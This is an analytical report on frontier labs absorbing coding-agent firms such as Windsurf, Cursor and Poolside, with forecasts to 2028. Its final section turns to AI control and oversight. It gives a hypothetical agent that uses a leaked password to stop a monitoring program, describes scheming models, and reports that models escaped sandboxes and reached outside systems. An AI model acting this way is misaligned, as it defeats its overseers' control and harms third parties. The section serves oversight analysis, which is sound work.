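### Motives, missing prices and the road not taken

The announcements are weak evidence of motive, because no company would announce that it wanted to remove a competitor. A lab could sincerely want a better product and also want one fewer rival. Hiring may explain some of the deals better than the stated reasons do. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, became chief technology officer of OpenAI's applications business, and the teams from Astral, Ona and Conductor were all due to join the buyer's own developers.

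A high price suggests that a start-up could have done well alone, but only four of the 13 deals have a published or reported price, and Neptune's is only an upper limit. Buyers commonly keep terms private. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, counted 1,271 AI acquisitions without disclosed terms in 2025, up from 398 in 2020. He expects that most were much smaller than the deals with published prices. If that is also true of the labs' purchases, those without prices include more companies that might not have survived alone.

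Ona's chief executive, Johannes Landgraf, wrote that weekly agent sessions had grown 13-fold since the start of 2026, and that he had not been thinking of a sale three months before he announced one. He listed the oldest bank in the United States among Ona's customers. A founder who has just sold a company has reason to describe it as thriving, and a growth rate without a starting figure is not enough to work out how much money Ona made. But his account fits a company that could have stayed independent for at least another year or two better than it fits one that had to sell.

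There is much less evidence about Conductor. It had been on the market for only 16 months, and it depended on agents from labs that could add the same feature to their own apps. It might have grown into a serious competitor, or Anthropic and OpenAI might have made it redundant by the summer of 2027.

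## The Windsurf and Cursor cases

Windsurf and Cursor both made code editors with a built-in agent and offered models from several labs. In each case, one of those labs moved to restrict access to its models over the sale of the company. Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, but it reversed the decision three months later.

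### Windsurf and its three suitors

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic cut back Windsurf's supply of Claude. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), a commentary on the later Cursor dispute, puts Windsurf's notice at less than five days. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) describes the cut as a large reduction in direct access. Windsurf could still buy some capacity from other companies that host Claude, though it said this was not enough.

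Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision by saying it was odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to State of AI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers who would stay. OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf, so Anthropic was acting on the prospect of a sale.

OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate ran out in July without a sale, and press reports named Microsoft as one obstacle. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI did not want those rights to extend to Windsurf's. Google then made the kind of acquihire that merger rules handle badly, hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with a co-founder and some of the researchers. It reportedly paid $2.4 billion, partly for a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology, and took no stake in the company.

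Windsurf lost its founders but kept its code editor, its customers and most of its staff. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying what remained, including a business with $82 million in annual revenue. It also announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again, about six weeks after losing it.

### How SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX's deal with Cursor began with an exclusive call option, a right to buy at an agreed price with no obligation to do so. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, citing the merger agreement, reports that Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, granted the option on April 19, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026), SpaceX could either buy the company for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the work the two had done together.

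Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor had been in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, up from almost $30 billion at the end of 2025, which is further evidence that it could have carried on alone. SpaceX's price was 20% above the valuation other investors were apparently ready to accept. Some investors told Fortune that a stock-market listing was the only natural end point, and that Cursor would first have to fix the economics of serving each customer. Others expected a very large acquisition, with OpenAI as a possible buyer.

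If SpaceX had declined to buy Cursor, Cursor would still have received $10 billion, five times the sum it was trying to raise. The two companies also had a separate computing agreement. They had already found a way to work together under separate ownership, which weakens the argument that Cursor had to be sold to get computing power.

In June, days after its stock-market listing, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to pay the $60 billion entirely in its new shares. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that a SpaceX subsidiary called X67 merged into Cursor, which survived as a wholly owned SpaceX subsidiary. The number of shares depended on SpaceX's average price over the seven trading days before closing, so Cursor's owners would get $60 billion worth whichever way the market moved.

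The sale closed on August 14, after regulatory approval. The two companies had already released two models together, Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 two days before the closing. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* notes that Grok 4.5 was aimed at coding, legal and finance work and cost less than its rivals.

### OpenAI's notice and its reversal

In its August 28 notice, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on November 12. That gave Cursor 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI also said that Cursor would get no future models in the meantime, which ruled out the unreleased Astra.

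OpenAI gave two examples of why it distrusted the new owner. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to State of AI, the admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI added that as its models became more capable, it became more accountable for how customers used them. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework.

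Musk replied that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, who ran Cursor, was more conciliatory, saying that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic, that the two teams were talking, and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Some developers found the 5% hard to believe, and Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss. The figure also measures traffic, so it is weak evidence of how many people relied on OpenAI's models for a few difficult jobs.

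Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that, hours after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic, by contrast, would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

On November 12 OpenAI extended the deadline, and its models stayed in Cursor. A new agreement, dated December 2, gives Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin reports that OpenAI said the agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use its models and their outputs, and that "technical progress" by the two teams had made the agreement possible. Neither company has explained what that progress was. It could be a way to detect distillation, or to keep OpenAI's outputs away from the people who train Grok, but these are guesses.

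Cursor's users therefore never lost access to OpenAI's existing models. The harm to them came from uncertainty and a possible delay of up to three months in getting new models. That is closer to the worse service that Besanson's model predicts than to an outright refusal to supply.

### The clause that set the timetable

A change-of-control clause lets one party end a contract if the other party gets a new owner. Without one, a supplier may be unable to end the contract. In a merger like Cursor's, the company that signed the contract still exists and only its shareholders change, so the contract normally continues.

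OpenAI wrote that its clause gave it only a limited time to cancel. If a supplier that is unsure about a new owner lets such a deadline pass, it may have to supply that owner until the contract expires. If it gives notice, it can still negotiate and withdraw the notice later. Even a supplier that would prefer to continue therefore has reason to give notice first. This makes the August announcement weaker evidence than it appeared that OpenAI firmly wanted to leave, and the December reversal less surprising.

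The clause also gave OpenAI bargaining power it did not have in July. A company that buys an agent because it offers a range of models may find after closing that it has to pay again or make promises to keep some of them.

Customers are in a weaker position, because they aren't party to these contracts and usually can't read them. State of AI advises businesses to ask the makers of their tools who holds a change-of-control right, how much notice it requires, and which models the maker has a contract to supply. A company that needs two months to approve a new coding tool could just have approved one within OpenAI's 76 days, but not within the few days' notice Windsurf got.

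### Who stood to gain users

In the earlier example, a lab earned 6 on each user it supplied through another company and 20 on each user of its own agent. Cutting off that company was therefore profitable only if more than 30% of the affected users moved to the lab's agent.

Suppose Cursor had 1,000 users and 50 of them relied on OpenAI's models, in line with Truell's 5%. OpenAI would lose 300 by cutting Cursor off, and more than 15 of the 50 would have to move to Codex to more than make up for the loss. That is possible, since people who prefer OpenAI's models might well like its agent. But the others could stay in Cursor and switch to Claude, Gemini or Grok. Cursor would lose at most 5% of its users, too few to weaken it much as a competitor.

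Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cutoff by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a personal key would not have worked with several of Cursor's most convenient features, which need access through Cursor itself. If 20 of the 50 developers had accepted that limitation, OpenAI would have kept earning from them. It would have lost only 180 on the other 30 and needed just over nine of them to choose Codex. Allowing personal keys therefore made the cutoff easier on developers and also reduced its cost to OpenAI.

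Anthropic had more to gain and more to lose from a cutoff. State of AI describes Claude as the most heavily used model family in Cursor. If 500 of the 1,000 users relied on it (an invented figure), a cutoff would cost Anthropic 3,000, and Anthropic would come out ahead if more than 150 of them moved to Claude Code. It would also seriously damage Cursor. Yet Anthropic offered more supply. Perhaps it expected too few users to follow, or earned more from Cursor than the example assumes. OpenAI's notice had also just given Anthropic a chance to pick up OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic.

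Windsurf is harder to assess because there is no equivalent of the 5% figure. Claude was popular with programmers, Claude Code had become generally available in May 2025, and Windsurf had only five days to arrange a substitute, so Anthropic could have expected to win some users. Other labs' models and the remaining hosted capacity limited the number.

### Distrust, rivalry and foreclosure

The incentive to foreclose a competitor does not explain the timing in either case. It depends on how the sales a lab would lose compare with the users it would gain, and a change of owner need not affect either. Codex already competed with Cursor before August 14, and OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years. Anthropic resumed supplying Windsurf after Cognition bought it, although Cognition's Devin competes with Claude Code. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to win over Windsurf's users, July 2025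 would have been the ideal time to keep withholding supply, because Windsurf had just lost its founders.

A new owner changes who else benefits when a supplier provides models to an agent company. If the owner is a lab, it may learn from the outputs of a competitor's models, and the agent's success funds the lab's research. A supplier might therefore fear that the owner will cheat, or it might equally have no complaint about the owner's conduct and simply not want to help a rival.

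Fear of cheating fits OpenAI's behaviour fairly well. Musk's admission under oath is stronger evidence than a suspicion would be, and Cursor both handles OpenAI's outputs on its servers and trains its own models. A supplier with this fear should be willing to return if it gets good enough safeguards, and OpenAI did return, citing safeguards. It fits less well that OpenAI still let developers use its models in Cursor with their own keys, because those requests also pass through Cursor's servers and would have exposed some outputs to SpaceX. The volume would probably have been smaller, though, and OpenAI may have thought it could police individual accounts more easily.

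The December agreement is also consistent with ordinary bargaining. Its terms are private, so SpaceX may have offered a better price as well as stricter rules. OpenAI wanted wider use of Astra, and Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports that the deal will bring the models to more developers and businesses.

Kaplan explained the Windsurf decision in terms of rivalry, saying only that selling to OpenAI would be odd, and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking any contract. The shortage of computing power could partly explain the decision instead, since a lab that can't serve everyone may reasonably drop a customer that is about to leave. But Anthropic found the capacity again within days of OpenAI's bid failing, which suggests that the buyer's identity mattered more.

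Distrust therefore explains OpenAI's conduct toward Cursor at least as well as foreclosure does, while reluctance to supply a rival lab better explains the Windsurf case. The motive matters little to a developer who loses access to a model, but it greatly affects whether a contract can solve the problem. Safeguards can reduce a supplier's fear of copying, but they do not help when the supplier does not want its rival to succeed.

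### Anthropic as SpaceX's customer

Anthropic has cut off rival labs on other occasions. In the summer of 2025 it revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude in a dispute over benchmarking. In January 2026 it stopped xAI engineers from using Claude, which they had accessed through Cursor. According to State of AI, an xAI co-founder told staff that productivity would suffer and that the team would speed up work on its own coding models.

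Cursor was independent in January, and Anthropic kept supplying it while blocking one group of Cursor's users. A lab can therefore act against a rival without cutting off the agent company the rival uses. The episode may also have given xAI's owners a reason to want their own coding tool. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, secured its option on Cursor in April. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it, since SpaceX was already behind in coding and may have wanted Cursor anyway.

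By August, Anthropic had stronger contractual grounds than OpenAI for dropping Cursor. Its terms forbid customers to build products that compete with its own, whereas OpenAI's and Google's terms mainly restrict training models. But in May, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX close to $45 billion for computing power, or roughly $15 billion a year, according to an Axios report cited by The Next Web. Anthropic tied the agreement to higher usage limits for Claude Code and for the businesses that buy its models.

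Anthropic and SpaceX can now hurt each other. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, SpaceX would lose the most popular models in a product that cost it $60 billion. SpaceX could make it harder for Anthropic to get the computing power that Claude Code needs, at least when the contract comes up for renewal or Anthropic wants more. This can influence both companies' decisions even if neither makes a threat. OpenAI had no comparable tie to SpaceX, so it had less to lose by leaving.

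In November 2025 Google launched Antigravity, a code editor built by the team it had hired from Windsurf. The editor offered Claude as well as Google's Gemini models, so Anthropic was willing to supply an editor that a rival lab owned outright. Google was also a large shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power.

Anthropic has not explained why it stayed with Cursor, and revenue alone might be the reason. SpaceX and Anthropic's dependence on each other is also likely to become less equal. Cursor is training its own models on SpaceX's computers, and if its users adopt those models, SpaceX will need Claude less while Anthropic may need the computers as much as before. An agent company that relies on this kind of truce cannot control how long it lasts.

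### How far two cases go

The Windsurf case gives unusually clear evidence that ownership affects access. Anthropic supplied the company, cut back when a rival lab was about to buy it, and resumed when a different buyer appeared, while the editor and its users stayed much the same. In the Cursor case, OpenAI explicitly cited the change of owner.

These cases cannot show how often this happens. The press covers disputes between famous companies but is unlikely to report that a supplier renewed a contract after a sale. Fractional AI's partnership with OpenAI ended when a venture backed by Anthropic bought Fractional, which suggests that some breaks get less attention. Calculating a rate would require a list of agent companies that changed owners and the models each one offered before and after.

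The effect on users is equally uncertain. Windsurf's users lost much of their model access for about six weeks, but in the same period they read that OpenAI was buying the company and then that its founders had gone to Google. Any users who left may have done so for reasons other than the missing models. Cursor's users faced a threat that OpenAI never fully carried out. The best evidence would be Cursor's records, which could show whether people who relied on OpenAI's models left after August 28 at a higher rate than people who used Claude, and whether those who switched models finished fewer of their tasks.

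## A forecast of how many agent companies will stay independent

In January 2025, five companies that sold coding agents or AI code editors had valuations of at least $1 billion. By December 2026, frontier labs had absorbed two of them, Windsurf and Cursor. The chip maker Nvidia had made a deal to hire 109 people from a third, Poolside. Cognition and Replit were still independent.

If labs kept absorbing such companies at the same rate, Cognition and Replit, the two still independent, would each have about a 42% chance of being absorbed by the end of 2028. That number is unreliable because it is based on only five companies, and it looks too high for these two because both have advantages. Estimates of 15% for Cognition and 25% for Replit seem more plausible.

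### Turning deals into a yearly rate

Suppose an observer follows ten independent companies for two years. Seven stay independent, which gives 14 company-years. Labs absorb the other three after 8, 14 and 20 months, which adds 3.5. Three absorptions in 17.5 company-years is a rate of about 0.17 per company per year.

The chance that a lab absorbs a given company within some number of years is then

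P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

where exp is the exponential function. Over two years this gives 29%. Doubling 0.17 would give 34%, which is too high because a company that joins a lab in the first year can't join one again in the second.

Counting company-years works even when companies leave the group for other reasons. If a bank bought one of the ten after a year, that year would still count as time in which no lab absorbed it. But the formula assumes that labs absorb every company at the same constant rate. That is plainly untrue of AI companies, so the result is only a starting point.

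### The group of January 2025

The real group consists of companies that had reached a $1 billion valuation by January 2025 and whose main product was a coding agent or an AI code editor. Replit only just qualified, because its last funding round before that date, in 2023, valued it at $1.16 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*. Windsurf was then called Codeium.

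| Company | What happened by early December 2026 | Months counted |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Google hired its leaders in July 2025, and Cognition bought the rest | 6 |
| Cursor | SpaceX bought it in August 2026 | 19 |
| Poolside | Nvidia licensed its software and agreed to hire 109 staff in August 2026 | 20 |
| Cognition | Independent | 23 |
| Replit | Independent | 23 |

The months add up to about 7.6 company-years. Two absorptions in that time give a rate of 0.26 per company per year, which implies a 42% chance that a given company is absorbed in the 25 months to the end of 2028.

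The group is so small that the true absorption rate could be very different from the estimate. If the true rate were 0.07 a year, there would be a one-in-ten chance of seeing two or more absorptions, and if it were 0.70, a one-in-ten chance of seeing two or fewer. Those rates give absorption probabilities of 14% and 77%, which is an 80% range for the estimate.

The estimate also depends on how Poolside is classified. Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a licence to its software for building AI models, and Poolside insisted in a letter to shareholders that this was not an acquisition (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in what remains of Poolside, at a valuation of $12 billion (ServerNews, 2026, *NVIDIA выплатит Poolside за лицензию $6 млрд*). The deal looks much like Google's with Windsurf, but Nvidia mainly sells chips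 and isn't a frontier lab in the sense used here. Counting Nvidia as one would raise the estimate from 42% to 56%. Counting only purchases of whole companies would leave just Cursor and lower the estimate to 24%.

A broader rule would have included smaller or less clear-cut companies, such as Augment Code, Magic, Sourcegraph, StackBlitz and Tabnine. If none of those five had joined a lab by December 2026, the rate would fall to 0.12 a year and the probability to 22%. This is a serious reason to think 42% is too high, because the five companies in the table are the ones labs had most reason to want.

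Other deals fall outside the group because the companies were too young. Conductor, which Meta bought in November 2026, did not launch its app until July 2025. A group fixed in January 2025 will miss any company that a lab buys within a year or two of its first product.

### What the survivors earn

Cognition's revenue and valuation rose very quickly in 2026. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $492 million in May and almost $900 million in September, according to Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026). Its September funding round brought in over $2 billion at a valuation of $48 billion. By December 3, its run-rate revenue was over $1.4 billion, and it had raised another round of more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion (Cognition, 2026).

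These valuations are high but have mostly kept pace with revenue. *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* (Dina, 2026) put the September valuation at about 53 times run-rate revenue, nearly the same as in May. The December figures give a multiple of at most 56.

Run-rate revenue can fall quickly if customers pay by use, and it isn't profit. Cognition's December announcement gives no figure for costs or profit, though the company says it has made Devin sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient. Still, Cognition has raised more than $5 billion in three months. Cursor was trying to raise $2 billion when it gave SpaceX the right to buy the company.

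Replit, whose agent is popular with people with no training in programming, has grown even faster from a smaller base. It took in $2.8 million in all of 2024. By May 2026 its chief executive, Amjad Masad, described it as heading for a run rate of $1 billion, according to *Replit’s Amjad Masad on the Cursor deal*. Investors valued it at $3 billion in 2025, when its annualized revenue was $150 million, and at $9 billion in a $400 million funding round it announced in March 2026. If its growth has continued, a buyer would probably have to pay more than $9 billion now.

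Masad has said he would rather not sell. That deserves only a little weight, because Ona's chief executive wasn't thinking of a sale three months before he announced one.

Investors are also still funding newer independent companies. CodeRabbit, which reviews code that AI agents have written, raised $143 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CodeRabbit Series C*). A count that follows only the companies from January 2025 will therefore show a decline even if the total number of independent companies is growing.

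### Why a survivor might still sell

Computing costs are the most obvious pressure. Cursor wanted SpaceX's GPUs to train its models, and Poolside, which also built its own models, restructured around a deal with a chip maker. An agent company that trains models to escape its suppliers may come to depend on whoever can provide the computers.

Labs' own agents also put pressure on independent companies, since their flat-rate subscriptions are hard to match. Labs also keep expanding into their customers' businesses. In June 2026, a briefing listed in The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* described customers as increasingly fearful of Anthropic's power and the apps it was launching to compete with theirs. A founder who fears a supplier could sell to it, but could equally sell to one of its rivals or use other models.

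Dependence on rival labs' models can discourage an agent company from selling or push it toward a sale. A company known to be considering a sale to one lab may lose access to another lab's models before any sale happens, as Windsurf did. That risk is a reason not to start talks, but once talks are public, the company may need the buyer more.

Replit shows how a company can move closer to a lab without being sold. In August 2026 it introduced Free Mode, which lets paying subscribers do simple work without using up their monthly allowance. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Free Mode runs only on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and is now the default for Core and Pro subscribers. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks earlier, which Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said made the service possible. He called Free Mode the first of many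 joint launches.

Replit's agent still sends a task to another model when Luna isn't suitable. A week later, Replit announced a broader system that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost (*Intelligent Model Routing*, 2026). Replit therefore has a favoured supplier but can still switch. It is also tied to Google, whose AI Futures Fund took part in the 2025 funding round.

### Why a survivor might stay independent

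Cognition's price is probably its best protection against a takeover. At the 20% premium SpaceX paid for Cursor, Cognition would cost about $94 billion, which few buyers could afford. Its latest investors presumably expect it to eventually be worth well over $78 billion, and a stock-market listing is the most likely way for them to sell at such a price. But the protection lasts only as long as the high valuation. If Cognition's growth stalled, its investors might welcome an offer they would refuse today.

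Cheaper models help too. Breunig (2026), in *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch*, describes using Anthropic's Fable to work out a design and then handing the routine coding to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that costs about a ninth as much. If an agent company that used only Fable moved 80% of its work to GLM, its model bill would fall by about 71%, assuming both models needed the same number of tokens. That would leave it more room to compete with a lab's subscription.

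The same change also threatens agent companies. The Next Web reported that businesses were moving to open-source harnesses that send work to cheaper models, some of them because Cursor had raised its prices. Some claimed to have cut costs by 97%. Switching from Fable to GLM can't explain such a large saving, since moving every task would save only 89% at Breunig's ratio. The businesses may have used even cheaper models, sent fewer tokens or stopped paying an agent company's markup. In the last case, cheap models would make an agent company less likely to need a lab but more likely to lose its customers.

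Customers who want a choice of models are a more dependable source of support. Breunig argues that Fable's access controls and data-retention rules made companies, and even countries, think harder about where they send their data. An independent agent that works with several labs suits these customers, but would appeal to them less if one of the labs bought it. A buyer would have to account for that loss in its offer.

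Finally, a company that wants to sell can find a buyer other than a lab. Nvidia's deal with Poolside and Cognition's purchase of what was left of Windsurf are examples. A sale to either kind of buyer ends the company's independence, but only a sale to a lab puts its agent under the same owner as a leading model.

### Probabilities to the end of 2028

The forecasts below start from the figures for the main group (42%) and the broader group (22%) and adjust for the pressures described above. The adjustments are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably make different ones. "Smaller company" means an independent coding-agent maker that has outside investors and a valuation below $1 billion in December 2026.

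| Outcome by December 31, 2028 | Cognition | Replit | A smaller company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier lab buys the whole company | 12% | 19% | 6% |
| A frontier lab hires its core team | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Another buyer takes the company or its core team | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| It declines without a sale | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| It stays independent without such a decline | 70% | 50% | 35% |

A company counts as having declined if it closes or its run-rate revenue falls below half its earlier peak. A company that lists on a stock market counts as staying independent. A minority stake or a supply contract, even an exclusive one, does not count as absorption, because outsiders could rarely agree on when such an arrangement had given a lab control.

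Cognition's chance of absorption, 15%, is well below the starting range because the company is expensive and has raised a lot of cash. Replit's chance is near the bottom of that range. Replit would probably be cheaper to buy than Cognition and is already close to OpenAI, but it is growing fast and its founder is reluctant to sell. The past rate is weak evidence, so anything from 5% to 30% for Cognition and from 10% to 45% for Replit would be defensible.

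If the two outcomes were unrelated, the chance that labs absorb at least one of the companies would be 36%. It is probably a little lower, about one in three, because the same events would raise or lower both companies' chances of being absorbed.

The column for smaller companies has the weakest basis because there is no list of them from which to calculate a rate. Labs have bought or hired from only a handful of agent companies since 2024, out of far more start-ups, so a typical small company is unlikely to get an offer. Labs' subscriptions and free harnesses are a greater threat to it. If a lab is interested, an acquihire is more likely than it would be for Cognition or Replit, because a small company has fewer customers worth paying for.

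### Companies absorbed and work absorbed

The number of companies that labs absorb can be a misleading measure of how much coding work the labs control. Suppose labs' own agents do 60 of every 100 coding tasks, and eight independent companies' agents do five each. If a lab buys one of the eight, the labs' share rises to 65%. If the labs buy none of them but their own agents take over half of the eight companies' work, the labs' share rises to 80%.

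The share can also fall while labs are buying companies. Cognition reported that the number of Devin's code changes that customers accepted each day rose by 95% between September and early December 2026. If the labs' agents grew more slowly over the same period, Cognition gained share relative to them soon after SpaceX bought the best-known independent company.

The company that owns an agent may not be the one that supplies its model. When a Replit subscriber uses Free Mode, Replit, an independent company, runs the agent and OpenAI runs the model. That work would count as Replit's in a tally by agent and as OpenAI's in a tally by model. Free Mode probably increased OpenAI's share of the tally by model, although it involved no acquisition.

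Many agents sign the code changes they make, so a researcher could partly check the share of work by counting each agent's accepted changes in public repositories every quarter. The count would leave out private code, which is most of what large businesses write, and would give a corrected typo the same weight as a new feature.

Labs' own agents will more likely than not do a larger share of coding work by the end of 2028 than they do now, even if labs buy neither Cognition nor Replit. Labs can lower the price of their agents whenever they like and use a new model in them the day it is ready.

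### Events that should change the estimate

If Cognition lists on the stock market, its chance of being absorbed should fall below 10%, because its investors could then sell their shares without a buyer for the whole company. If it raises a new funding round at a lower valuation, the chance should rise to perhaps 25%. For Replit, the clearest warning would be dropping other labs' models and using only OpenAI's, which should raise its chance to about 40%. If a lab refused to supply either company, that company's chance would also rise, but by less if it kept most of its customers on other models.

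Some of the best evidence for this forecast will come from the buyers. Anthropic has filed to go public, and tradable shares would let it pay for a large acquisition as SpaceX did. If Cursor's revenue grows under SpaceX, other labs may want a similar deal. The Next Web noted, however, that the shift toward cheaper models supports owning the computers but counts against paying $60 billion for the software that runs on them. If Cursor's users leave for cheaper tools, buying Cognition at $94 billion would be hard to justify.

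If a competition authority blocked a large purchase, further purchases would be less likely, but acquihires might become more likely. If open-weight models fell far behind the labs' best models on routine coding, agent companies would lose their cheapest alternative, and the estimates for both Cognition and Replit should rise.

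## What outsiders can see of AI agents used inside labs

The labs will keep running agents on their own code, experiments and computers, whoever ends up owning Cognition and Replit. A change of owner can only reduce scrutiny that already exists, so it matters how much of this work outsiders can see now. Outsiders learned a good deal in 2026, mostly because Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of what had gone wrong. The law requires labs to disclose much less than those accounts did.

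### How an agent can do harm before its release

When a lab sells a model, it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it logs and meters customers' access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much looser these controls can be inside a lab. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal agent may be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. It may also direct other agents, with little human oversight of the whole group.

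Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to restart a failed training run before morning. The agent finds that a monitoring program is using memory the run needs. It has no permission to stop that program, but it can read a password that another engineer left in a shared folder, and it uses the password to stop the program anyway. The run succeeds. The agent has acted against its instructions on the computers where the lab is training its next model, even though no customer has ever used it.

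An agent might also act this way in pursuit of a hidden goal, which Stix and colleagues call scheming. They add that a lab might even use such a model in place of its safety researchers without realizing it was scheming. In their other scenario, which could happen even if AI agents obeyed their instructions, AI speeds up AI research enough that one company could gain a great deal of power before governments or the public noticed.

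Faster research also leaves less time for ordinary checks. Suppose a lab produces a new internal model every six months and needs three weeks to test each one. If agents made its research six times as fast, a new model would arrive about every month, and testing would take up most of that time. The lab would have to speed up the tests, drop some of them or keep its researchers waiting for a model that might soon be out of date.

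Agents overstepped their limits several times in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models gained access to other organisations' systems during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. OpenAI also described a model that took unwanted actions while staff were using it for everyday work. When the company replayed a small set of those sessions, new monitoring caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity.

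These incidents are poor evidence of scheming. In Anthropic's tests, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Excessive persistence is a simpler explanation than a hidden goal, but it can still cause damage if the agent can reach a training cluster.

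Stix and colleagues proposed five safeguards in April 2025. Labs would test for scheming before internal use as well as before release, restrict who could use their strongest systems and for what, and have a board and a dedicated team supervise internal use. Only the other two safeguards involve anyone outside the company. Labs would tell selected government agencies what their internal systems could do, and would draw up emergency plans with governments. Stix and colleagues wanted all five because they expected each to miss something.

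### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published more than any other lab about its internal use of AI agents. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do much serious harm covertly, and that the misbehaviour it knows about would probably do little damage. The company considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe and pervasive misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. It also expects its monitoring and other controls to prevent much of the remaining harm, and thinks its customers' use of the models is less likely to cause a catastrophe than its own use.

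ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the 186-page document raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report covers models up to July 15, 2026. The most capable of them was one that Anthropic used only internally and called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest released model, and reports that it had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

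METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined the argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reassurance is temporary because the next model may be capable enough.

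They called the report itself "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring, though not necessarily underestimated the overall risk.

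The review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. The unused veto is still hard to interpret, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

### More access and more redactions

METR had much more information for the two further assessments it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which the company had revised since its previous risk report.

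The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

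So the lighter review appeared without redactions, while the deeper one rests largely on evidence that readers can't see. This will probably happen again, because a reviewer who learns how a lab does its research learns trade secrets, which the lab has a good commercial reason to keep unpublished.

Outsiders learn more about a model's risks when a lab releases it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, in part because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion because the model had by then been on the market for some time, METR had tested it, and there were no public reports of it automating research in any important field. A model like Model 2, which stays inside the company,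 cannot produce that kind of evidence.

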